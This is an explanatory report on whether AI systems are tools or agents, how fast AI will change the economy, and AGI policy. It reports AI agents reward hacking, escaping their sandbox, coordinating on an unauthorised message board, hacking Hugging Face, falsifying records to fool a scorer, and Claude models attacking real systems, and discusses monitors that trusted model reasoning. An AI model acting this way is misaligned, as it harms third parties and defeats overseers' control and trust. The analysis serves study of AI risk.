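The arguments by van Rooij and colleagues and by Landgrebe and Smith would change policy most if correct, but a government does not need to be certain they are wrong. A small chance that one of them is correct lowers a forecast only slightly. If that chance is 10%, an official who would otherwise give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 should still give it 45%.

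## Are current AI systems tools or autonomous agents?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are tools in some respects and agents in others. Companies own them, people set their tasks, and no court can punish them. But some work for a day or more without further instructions and choose their own steps. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers while trying to cheat on a test. Some sceptics call such systems mere tools, but that would imply that AGI is far off only if "tool" meant that the systems can't finish long pieces of work by themselves.

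### Three meanings of "agent"

In one sense of the word, an agent is something that has intentions. A thief who breaks a car window, for example, does so because he wants the radio and believes it is inside. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could want or believe anything.

"Agent" can also mean someone who bears responsibility. Undark (2026) points out that an AI system can simulate regret but "cannot truly bear sanction" or repair the damage it causes. A person or company can pay compensation or lose a licence.

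Engineers usually use "agent" in a more modest sense, to mean a system that pursues a goal through many steps that it selects itself. A chess program selects moves in this sense, though nobody thinks it wants to win. AIhub attributes some of the confusion to the word "autonomy". The philosopher Immanuel Kant used it to mean the capacity of rational beings to give themselves a moral law, while engineers use it to mean working without moment-to-moment human direction.

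Something can be an agent in one of these senses but not another. A guard dog that escapes and bites a postman chooses its own route, but its owner pays the damages. A company can owe damages even if it has no mind of its own.

Lawyers are already working out how to assign liability for harm done by software that pursues goals but may have no intentions, without having to settle whether it has a mind. Many laws, including parts of copyright and criminal law, make liability depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such laws might let people escape liability when a program does the harm. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that courts have always inferred intent from conduct or assigned it for practical reasons, and could do the same with AI. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose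 a legal fiction for tracing blame through a system that acts very independently but is not a legal person.

### The case that AI is a tool

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, 2025) compares LLMs with libraries, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use knowledge that others have built up. The market price of wheat, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a farmer can act on without meeting any of them. An LLM similarly condenses an enormous amount of text. On this view, asking whether an LLM is cleverer than a person makes as little sense as asking whether a library is. The technology could still be very important, since printing and markets changed whole societies.

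The comparison suits a trained network that only predicts text. But developers turn the network into an agent by putting it in a loop:

1. A program gives the model a goal and a list of actions it can request, such as running code or opening a web page.
2. The model writes a request.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context.
4. The model writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

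A library has no such loop. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward whole sequences of steps that end in success, so the model reflects more than human-written text. The library comparison therefore fits a chatbot answering a question much better than a system that has spent a day rewriting software.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AGI is a useful threshold, call AI a tool for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. People would lose control only if a capable system gained a great deal of power and then used it against human interests. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop such a system from gaining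 power, so they concentrate on giving it safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit AI systems' power, which they think people can do without a technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. Any of the three could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, someone might think people should keep AI as a tool because it won't stay one otherwise. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", though it says some of their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons.

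Hattiangadi and colleagues, who think an unknown bottleneck could block an intelligence explosion, describe AI "agents" as LLMs that can write code and have access to software and databases. They argue that these systems lack the intentions of human agents and cannot be held accountable, so it is misleading to say that a model went "rogue" or disobeyed if that implies intention or guilt. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that the same vocabulary misdirects public concern and leads to bad laws.

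| Argument | What it denies | What would follow for forecasts and risk |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are like libraries or markets (Farrell and colleagues) | That an LLM is an individual mind | Later dates for AGI, if such a technology cannot go beyond what people already know |
| Capability is not power (Narayanan and Kapoor) | That a capable system must escape human control | Lower risk if people enforce the limits, but no particular date for AGI |
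| AI agents lack intentions and accountability (Hattiangadi and colleagues) | Intention and responsibility | People must answer for the harm, but AGI could still come early or late |

Goal pursuit matters most for forecasts and risk estimates. For example, a firm that wants to automate its accounts needs to know whether the system can finish them, and a security team needs to know whether a blocked system will stop or look for another way in.

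### How independently AI worked in 2026

Some of the best evidence comes from cybersecurity tests that went wrong, because companies published unusually detailed records of them. In the seven runs behind four incidents at Anthropic, Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, alternating between written reasoning and actions without any messages from a person. Time horizons are measured in human working time, so a 34-hour run does not imply a 34-hour time horizon.

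The systems at OpenAI were far more numerous and were active for longer. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, reported tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The actions happened too fast for a person to have approved each one.

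People still chose the tasks, supplied the computers and decided when the runs would end. The systems depended on people even more in ordinary research. In August, about three quarters of Anthropic's research and development still needed closer human involvement, and OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

AI systems can keep working for much longer than they can work reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a "capability-reliability gap" in 2025 and considered it a major barrier to useful agents. The gap has narrowed since, but a system that runs all weekend may still produce nothing useful.

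### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the limits of their abilities. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for anything that would help them pass the test.

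METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. An internal model that OpenAI never released accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the incident the first publicly known case of an AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack.

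OpenAI's explanation of a security incident involving AI models changed over the summer. In July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had become "hyperfocused" on a narrow test. In August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the incident a warning shot and referred to "dangerous actions that no human directed". A later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, said that OpenAI had first seen the incident mainly as a security problem. The company now attributed the intrusion to models responding to hard tasks with misaligned strategies, meaning ones that conflict with what the developers wanted.

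According to the August report, this happened partly because earlier training had rewarded some forms of cheating and the models rarely gave up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so days of further effort could not have improved their results.

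### Rogue agents or a negligent operator?

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* presents the incident as a textbook case of an AI pursuing its goals in unintended ways. Early LLMs could answer questions but could not carry out complex tasks, so companies added training in coding, hacking and games. In this account, that training instils goals at several levels. A model comes to favour succeeding at the current task, taking the kinds of action that brought success before, and gaining abilities that are useful for many tasks.

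Some of the agents' behaviour fits this well. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might help the whole group. One agent paused, writing that its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

But the investigators found few signs of wider ambitions. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified records, though the ones the investigators saw were easy-to-spot tests. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access. The loss of control would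 be much more serious if nobody could find or shut down the model.

The investigation had severe limits. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that three investigators had six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read them. OpenAI restricted the period the investigators could examine and gave them no access to the internal model that had done most of the work. Their findings about motives are the best available, but the investigators could easily have missed rare behaviour.

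Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI fully responsible because it trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and supervised them poorly for weeks. They see the models' behavior as a predictable result and call it reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. They point out that even robot vacuum cleaners have done it.

The missed warnings support them. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and another team found related evidence on 27 June. On 5 July an outage led the company to open a security incident. Jackson and Ford date the Hugging Face hack to 11 July, and OpenAI took another week to understand what was going on. The computer scientist Daniel Alabi, quoted by Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*, says OpenAI's mistake was to judge the risk only once, at the start of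 the test, instead of doing so again each time the models gained a new ability or tool.

The two readings are compatible because Hattiangadi and colleagues explain who was to blame, while Astral Codex Ten explains what caused the behaviour. The charge of negligence even depends on the models being agents in the engineers' sense. OpenAI should have supervised them more closely because they were likely to keep trying new routes to a goal.

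The comparison with a vacuum cleaner shows that a system can hack its reward without having intentions. It is much less reassuring about risk, because the damage depends on what the system can do. A vacuum cleaner that games its reward leaves a dirty floor, while OpenAI's models used the same kind of shortcut and gained access to another company's systems.

The incident is also a test of the claim that people decide how much power AI gets. OpenAI had not given these agents open internet access, and they obtained it anyway. Large numbers make containment harder. If each of 1,200 separate agents had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is

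1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%,

and a shared message board lets all the others use what one agent finds. The calculation assumes that the agents' chances are independent, which is unlikely for copies of the same model, but it shows why a barrier that stops nearly every agent may not be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had controls available and failed to use them. The company's repairs included better isolation, less internet access and more monitoring, and engineers already know how to do much of this. So the incident shows that a leading company failed to limit an AI system's power despite strong reasons to avoid an embarrassing failure, but it does not show that people are unable to do so.

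### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's tests went wrong in a simpler way. A contractor built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup left the models connected to the real internet. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, so the message-board explanation does not apply.

Anthropic's first report, in July, treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. By August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's own security and the models' alignment. In its September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

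To test the models' explanations, researchers restarted runs from a chosen point, changed the evidence and watched what happened next:

- **Claude Mythos 5** had published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An internal research model** stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. But in most of the reruns it carried on, so the original outcome may have been lucky.
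- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These experiments reveal little about whether Claude has intentions. Even with access to the models' internal activity, Anthropic found only weak evidence about why they made the statements they did. Goal pursuit is easier to study, because researchers can change the evidence given to the model and see which changes make it stop pursuing the goal. A safety rule based on how a model behaves in such tests would be much easier to apply than one based on what it "really believed."

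Anthropic described the main faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, so the results support a narrower fear than the word "rogue" suggests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. But the newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

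Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only these four of comparable severity. That doesn't give a useful rate for systems in the wider world, because most of those runs presumably never had a chance to attack anything real, and people rarely ask Claude to conduct a cyberattack in ordinary use. It is more worrying that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic was also judging its own models, though it has agreed to let METR investigate the same incidents.

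### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Researchers were arguing about whether to build tools or agents long before LLMs existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group worried about superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between the two. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* described an agent as a program that calculates which action would best achieve an aim and then takes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but shows a person the result, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, finds a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought even a very capable AI could work this way, and would be much safer if it did, because people could reject bad plans.

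Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that some plans are hard to check. A driver can see at a glance that a route is sensible, but a plan for a new medicine might run to thousands of steps and contain dangers that nobody notices. A person who approves such a plan without understanding it adds little safety.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, added the economic objection that waiting for people is slow in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and the AI needs ten seconds for each. The AI finishes in about 1.4 hours if it works alone. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, the task takes about 18 hours, and the person does nothing else in that time. A company that drops the approvals can undercut one that keeps them. Gwern also argued that agents will become more capable than tools, because a system that chooses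 its own experiments and calculations learns more from them.

Companies have largely done what Gwern predicted, but the pressure to do so is weaker when mistakes are expensive. If an approval costs $2 and one step in 10,000 would cause serious harm, checking every step pays for itself once the average harm exceeds $20,000, provided the person catches the bad steps. The company will count the full harm only if it has to pay for it, and in July Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at the university, says competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls by themselves. Legal liability would change that incentive, which is one practical reason to insist that the operator is responsible.

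Yoshua Bengio, one of Chan's co-authors on the intelligence explosion, wants to keep very capable AI from becoming an agent at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability attached to each answer. A Scientist AI could help human researchers, and it could also guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if

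P(harm | action, situation) > the permitted limit.

Such a guard should do better if it assesses the evidence independently and gives little weight to the agent's explanation. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. But separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same computer output without the earlier context.

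Scientist AI does not remove the economic pressure to build agents. Anyone with access to a system that predicts the results of actions could turn it back into Karnofsky's agent by putting it in a loop, asking which action would best achieve a goal, and having a program carry out the answer. The design could make one company's AI safer, but it would not stop others from building agents, and somebody would have to protect the system from misuse.

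### When does "only a tool" mean that AGI is far off?

The inference is strongest when "tool" means that a system lacks ability. OpenAI's charter and the survey definition of HLMI both require a system to work without help. A system that needs a person to correct it every hour meets neither definition, however well it writes. The amount of human steering that systems still need is therefore evidence of how far they are from AGI. It is weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive, because that distance can shrink quickly, as it did at Anthropic between March and August.

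If "tool" means something without intentions or responsibility, whether current AI systems are tools has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. A machine could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test while its owner remained liable for every mistake. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the expectation that AGI will come soon "baseless", but they support this with the argument about unknown bottlenecks, and their point about intentions doesn't strengthen it.

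AGI could arrive soon even if AI systems remain tools under human control. The tools Narayanan and Kapoor describe could become extremely capable, and a Scientist AI might answer research questions better than any person without taking actions of its own. If people used those answers to design better AI, AGI could arrive sooner.

The comparison with libraries matters more for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a technology that only passes on human knowledge could not do a scientist's job. People who accept the comparison therefore have some reason to expect AGI later. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the comparison, but it may still hold in fields where no program can check the answer.

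Autonomy is weak evidence of general ability. Computer worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s without any general ability. The agents in July worked for days, divided up tasks and found flaws that the software's makers had missed, but they also misunderstood how the test was scored and wasted much of that effort. They succeeded at hacking, which OpenAI was testing and had trained them to do, so their success is little evidence of whether the same models could run a school or design a bridge.

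Risk can therefore rise well before AGI arrives. One of the outside investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last. Even the sceptic Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expects more incidents of the same type and sees no guarantee that future models will be unable to do similar things.

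## How fast would capable AI change the economy?

One capable system can do serious damage, but an economy changes only when many firms change how they work. Some disputes about the pace of AI are therefore about adoption rather than ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades even if AI itself improves quickly. Their opponents think capable AI would itself do much of the work needed for firms to adopt it. So far, programmers who use AI write far more code but release only somewhat more software, and AI has had little visible effect on national productivity.

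### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor, who separate AI's capability from its power, also separate it from its economic effects. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a chain that runs from the invention of a method, through products and people's decisions to use them, to diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, calls the last two stages early adoption and adaptation. Slides by Narayanan give an example and a measure for each stage, and the essay explains what slows it down:

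| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to track it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | LLMs | Cost of computing; researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Costly mistakes during testing; know-how that nobody has written down | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn the risks | Surveys |
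| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to jobs, training, processes and laws | Economic indicators |

The limit on innovation explains why AI mastered chess long before driving. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took them over two decades because only small steps were safe. Medicine has the same problem, since clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years.

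Early adoption of AI looks fast if one counts users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But by the same essay's account, people used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Narayanan's slides convert this into a rise in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves a quarter of the time in the hours when people use it:

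productivity gain ≈ share of hours with AI × share of time saved.

Factory electrification, the main historical example of slow adaptation, took decades to raise productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment.

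A firm that adopts AI may have to experiment, as factories did with electric motors, but it does not have to wait for an old building to wear out. AI can also help redesign the work it is changing, which electric motors could not do. The comparison is good evidence that adaptation can take decades, but much weaker evidence that it has to take that long.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor added in 2026

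In July, Narayanan said adaptation to AI had "not really gotten started". He blamed unreliable AI as well as slow organisations. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes and detects its own failures. Firms can plan around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but they have to constantly check an agent that fails unpredictably.

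Claude Fable's strict scores in Humanity's First Exam suggest that reliability may have improved faster since then, but the questions are short, and firms care more about long tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI makes the middle layer faster. Narayanan estimates that in software the middle layer, writing and debugging code, was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third s times faster and changes nothing else, a whole project becomes

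1 / (2/3 + 1/(3s))

times as fast. Coding ten times faster speeds up the project 1.43 times, and instant coding speeds it up 1.5 times. To go beyond that, AI has to take over work in the other two layers, such as understanding what customers need and answering for what the firm releases.

Narayanan also argued that even AI able to build its own successor would not transform the economy by itself, because the main obstacles are outside the lab. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades, as firms and governments remove those obstacles. This is one reason he opposes a national race to AGI. But he accepts that a sudden change, such as AI rapidly improving itself, could make his framework a poor guide.

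### The case for rapid spread

Software can reach users as soon as it exists, and programmers have adopted AI very quickly. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million code contributions by about 160,000 developers. By the end of 2024, AI had helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States. Beginners used AI the most, but only experienced programmers became more productive.

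Competition also pushes firms to adopt AI before they have worked out how to use it well. A firm that delays for ten years may not survive that long if a rival can offer the same service for half the price. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the online-shopping company Shopify made effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

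The most important argument for rapid spread is that a capable enough system could do its own integration work. It could read a firm's records, connect its old software, write new procedures and check the results. In the newsletter post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings.

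On this view, the outer layers of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich will resist automation only until models improve. Their claim is partly a forecast of what AI will be unable to do, and such forecasts have a poor record. In the same July talk, Narayanan said that LLMs seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, and within months AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But part of the delivery layer depends on law and trust rather than on what AI can do. A hospital may need a named doctor to answer for a diagnosis even if the doctor adds nothing to its accuracy. Such rules will remain unless governments change them, however much models improve.

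### More code, slightly more software

Programming is a good early test because programmers adopted AI first. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI than without it. Later research on 16,223 Microsoft engineers found that they produced about 40% more code changes in the weeks when they used AI most. METR's trial had a stronger design because it assigned AI use at random, while the Microsoft engineers may have used AI more in busy weeks. But the trial tested tools that are now very old, so its result is mainly of historical interest.

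A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. Merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

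Not all of that increase came from the developers' own use of AI. To isolate that effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use. The order itself had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising as the developer used it more.

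The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, but this is weaker evidence of quality than it sounds, because the review process had also changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

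Both sides can find support in this study. AI took over part of the checking within months, as people who expect rapid spread would predict. But adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, much like the difference between new and old factories. The company also gave staff unlimited access to AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

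A pull request is still not a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The effects of using automatic code completion, interactive agents and autonomous agents together were:

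| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The sandwich formula gives a similar rise in output, 27%, if coding is a third of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The match may be partly luck, since commits don't measure speed.

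Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which the output of each stage depends on both the work coming from the stage before, A, and human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, a stage produces

Y = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3).

If AI's input (A) and people's input (H) both start at 1, multiplying A by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited supply of A raises it by only 26%. Raising output further would require people to do more at their stage of the work, or AI to replace them there too.

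The team then looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them. The study leaves out software that firms build for their own use, which can be useful without attracting customers, so it may miss some of the gains.

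### Building AI is not the same as using it

AI already affects gross domestic product (GDP), mostly because companies are spending so much to build it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the US economy with and without the data-centre boom. In the simulation, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The total was 0.6% when the rise in share prices was included, because shareholders spend more when share prices rise.

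Data-centre spending has a small effect on GDP because most of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so a $1,000 imported chip adds $1,000 to investment, and the same amount is subtracted as an import. Data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports made up about one percentage point of that. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model tends to produce small responses and can understate effects.

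Furman had earlier calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But that figure did not subtract imports or allow for what would have happened without the boom. Furman said at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

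None of these figures measures whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and called the signs of a gain "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The staff nevertheless expect large and lasting effects, and think most of the transition is still to come.

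### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, on how AI would affect the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with usual long-run forecasts of 1.7%.

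Survey respondents then considered a rapid scenario in which AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, AI could do years of research in months or days, and robots could help in any home or factory. Economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts taken together forecast around 4%. Raising annual growth from 2.5% to 3.5% shortens the time an economy takes to double from 28 years to 20. The experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

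These answers are cautious, given how extreme the scenario was. An ability counted in the scenario only if AI could match a person's cost and reliability, so unreliable AI cannot explain the caution. Respondents could still assume that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems would delay its use.

Some economists expect much faster growth. In a 2024 paper cited by Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. AI would then also do research and build more machines, which would produce still more research. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it can affect either have low value or are hard to automate reliably. The beliefs of Anthropic's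 staff imply very fast growth, much closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's view.

According to theahura, the whole argument depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can. But the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The survey's rapid scenario, however, describes AI that can do "most" tasks, which leaves some for people. If a few human tasks slow all the others, the economic difference between AI that can do most tasks and AI that can do all of them could be enormous, and the survey did not test it.

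### Slow technology, or the early phase of a fast one?

Weak effects today are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they are also what the first years of a rapid change would look like. Suppose AI has raised US output per hour by 0.5% so far, the middle of the range in Narayanan's slides. On one path that effect grows by a fifth each year, and on the other it doubles:

| Year | Effect grows by a fifth each year | Effect doubles each year |
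|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2027 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 2029 | 0.9% | 4% |
| 2031 | 1.2% | 16% |

In 2027 the two paths differ by 0.4 percentage points, which ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide. By the time national statistics clearly showed which path the economy was on, a fast change would be well under way. Firms may also lose output at first while staff learn new methods, so early figures could even make a fast change look slow.

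A more useful measure is how much finished work firms produce for each hour people spend deciding, checking and delivering. If AI is only speeding up the work between deciding and checking, this ratio will stay roughly flat however good the models become. If AI is also taking over the deciding, checking and delivering, the ratio should rise with each generation of models, first in software and then elsewhere.

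The closest existing evidence favours the slow path. Demirer and colleagues found that with code completion alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, a little over a quarter as much. With agents added, the gain in releases was only a sixth of the gain in commits. But their data end in early 2026, before the newest agents, and automated review at He and colleagues' company shows that a checking stage can change within a year. If later studies find that releases are catching up with commits and customers are using the extra software, the case for decades of delay will be much weaker.

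## Should AGI be an explicit goal?

A government that thinks firms will need decades to put AI to use has little reason to hurry towards AGI. One that thinks AGI could transform an economy by itself may want to build it first, or may think nobody should. OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2018, and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a national programme to reach it. Some critics want researchers to drop the goal, and some legislators want to outlaw superintelligence.

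### Two beliefs and four policies

What someone wants governments to do about AGI depends largely on when they expect it and on whether they think it is worth winning.

| | AGI is worth winning | AGI is too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is near** | Race: fund the leading companies, build data centres quickly and keep advanced chips from rivals | Pause or ban development, and get rivals to accept the same limits |
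| **AGI is far off** | Invest in adoption of the AI that already exists | Pursue narrower aims, such as better medicines, and agree on limits while nobody is close |

Two people can agree on the date and still want opposite policies. Suppose a government is considering a programme to reach AGI before its rivals. The programme is worth its cost if

p × (w × V − r × L) > C.

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives during the programme. The programme raises the chance of coming first by w, and V is the value of coming first instead of second. The extra haste raises the chance of a catastrophe by r, and L is the loss if one happens. C is the cost, including what the same money and people would have achieved elsewhere.

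The date affects only p. If w = 15%, V = 100, r = 2% and L = 500, in arbitrary units, the bracket equals 5. With C at 1, the programme is then worthwhile when p is above 20%, which is also the expert panel's chance of AGI by 2039. But if L is 800, the bracket is −1 and the programme is a mistake however soon AGI is coming. Nobody can measure V or L, so better forecasts alone would not end the argument.

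Some people think the race to build AGI is worth winning but that AGI is very dangerous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects powerful AI soon and does not want authoritarian states to build it first, but he thinks the industry is moving too fast. He wants companies to slow down without giving up the American lead.

### AGI as a company's mission

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

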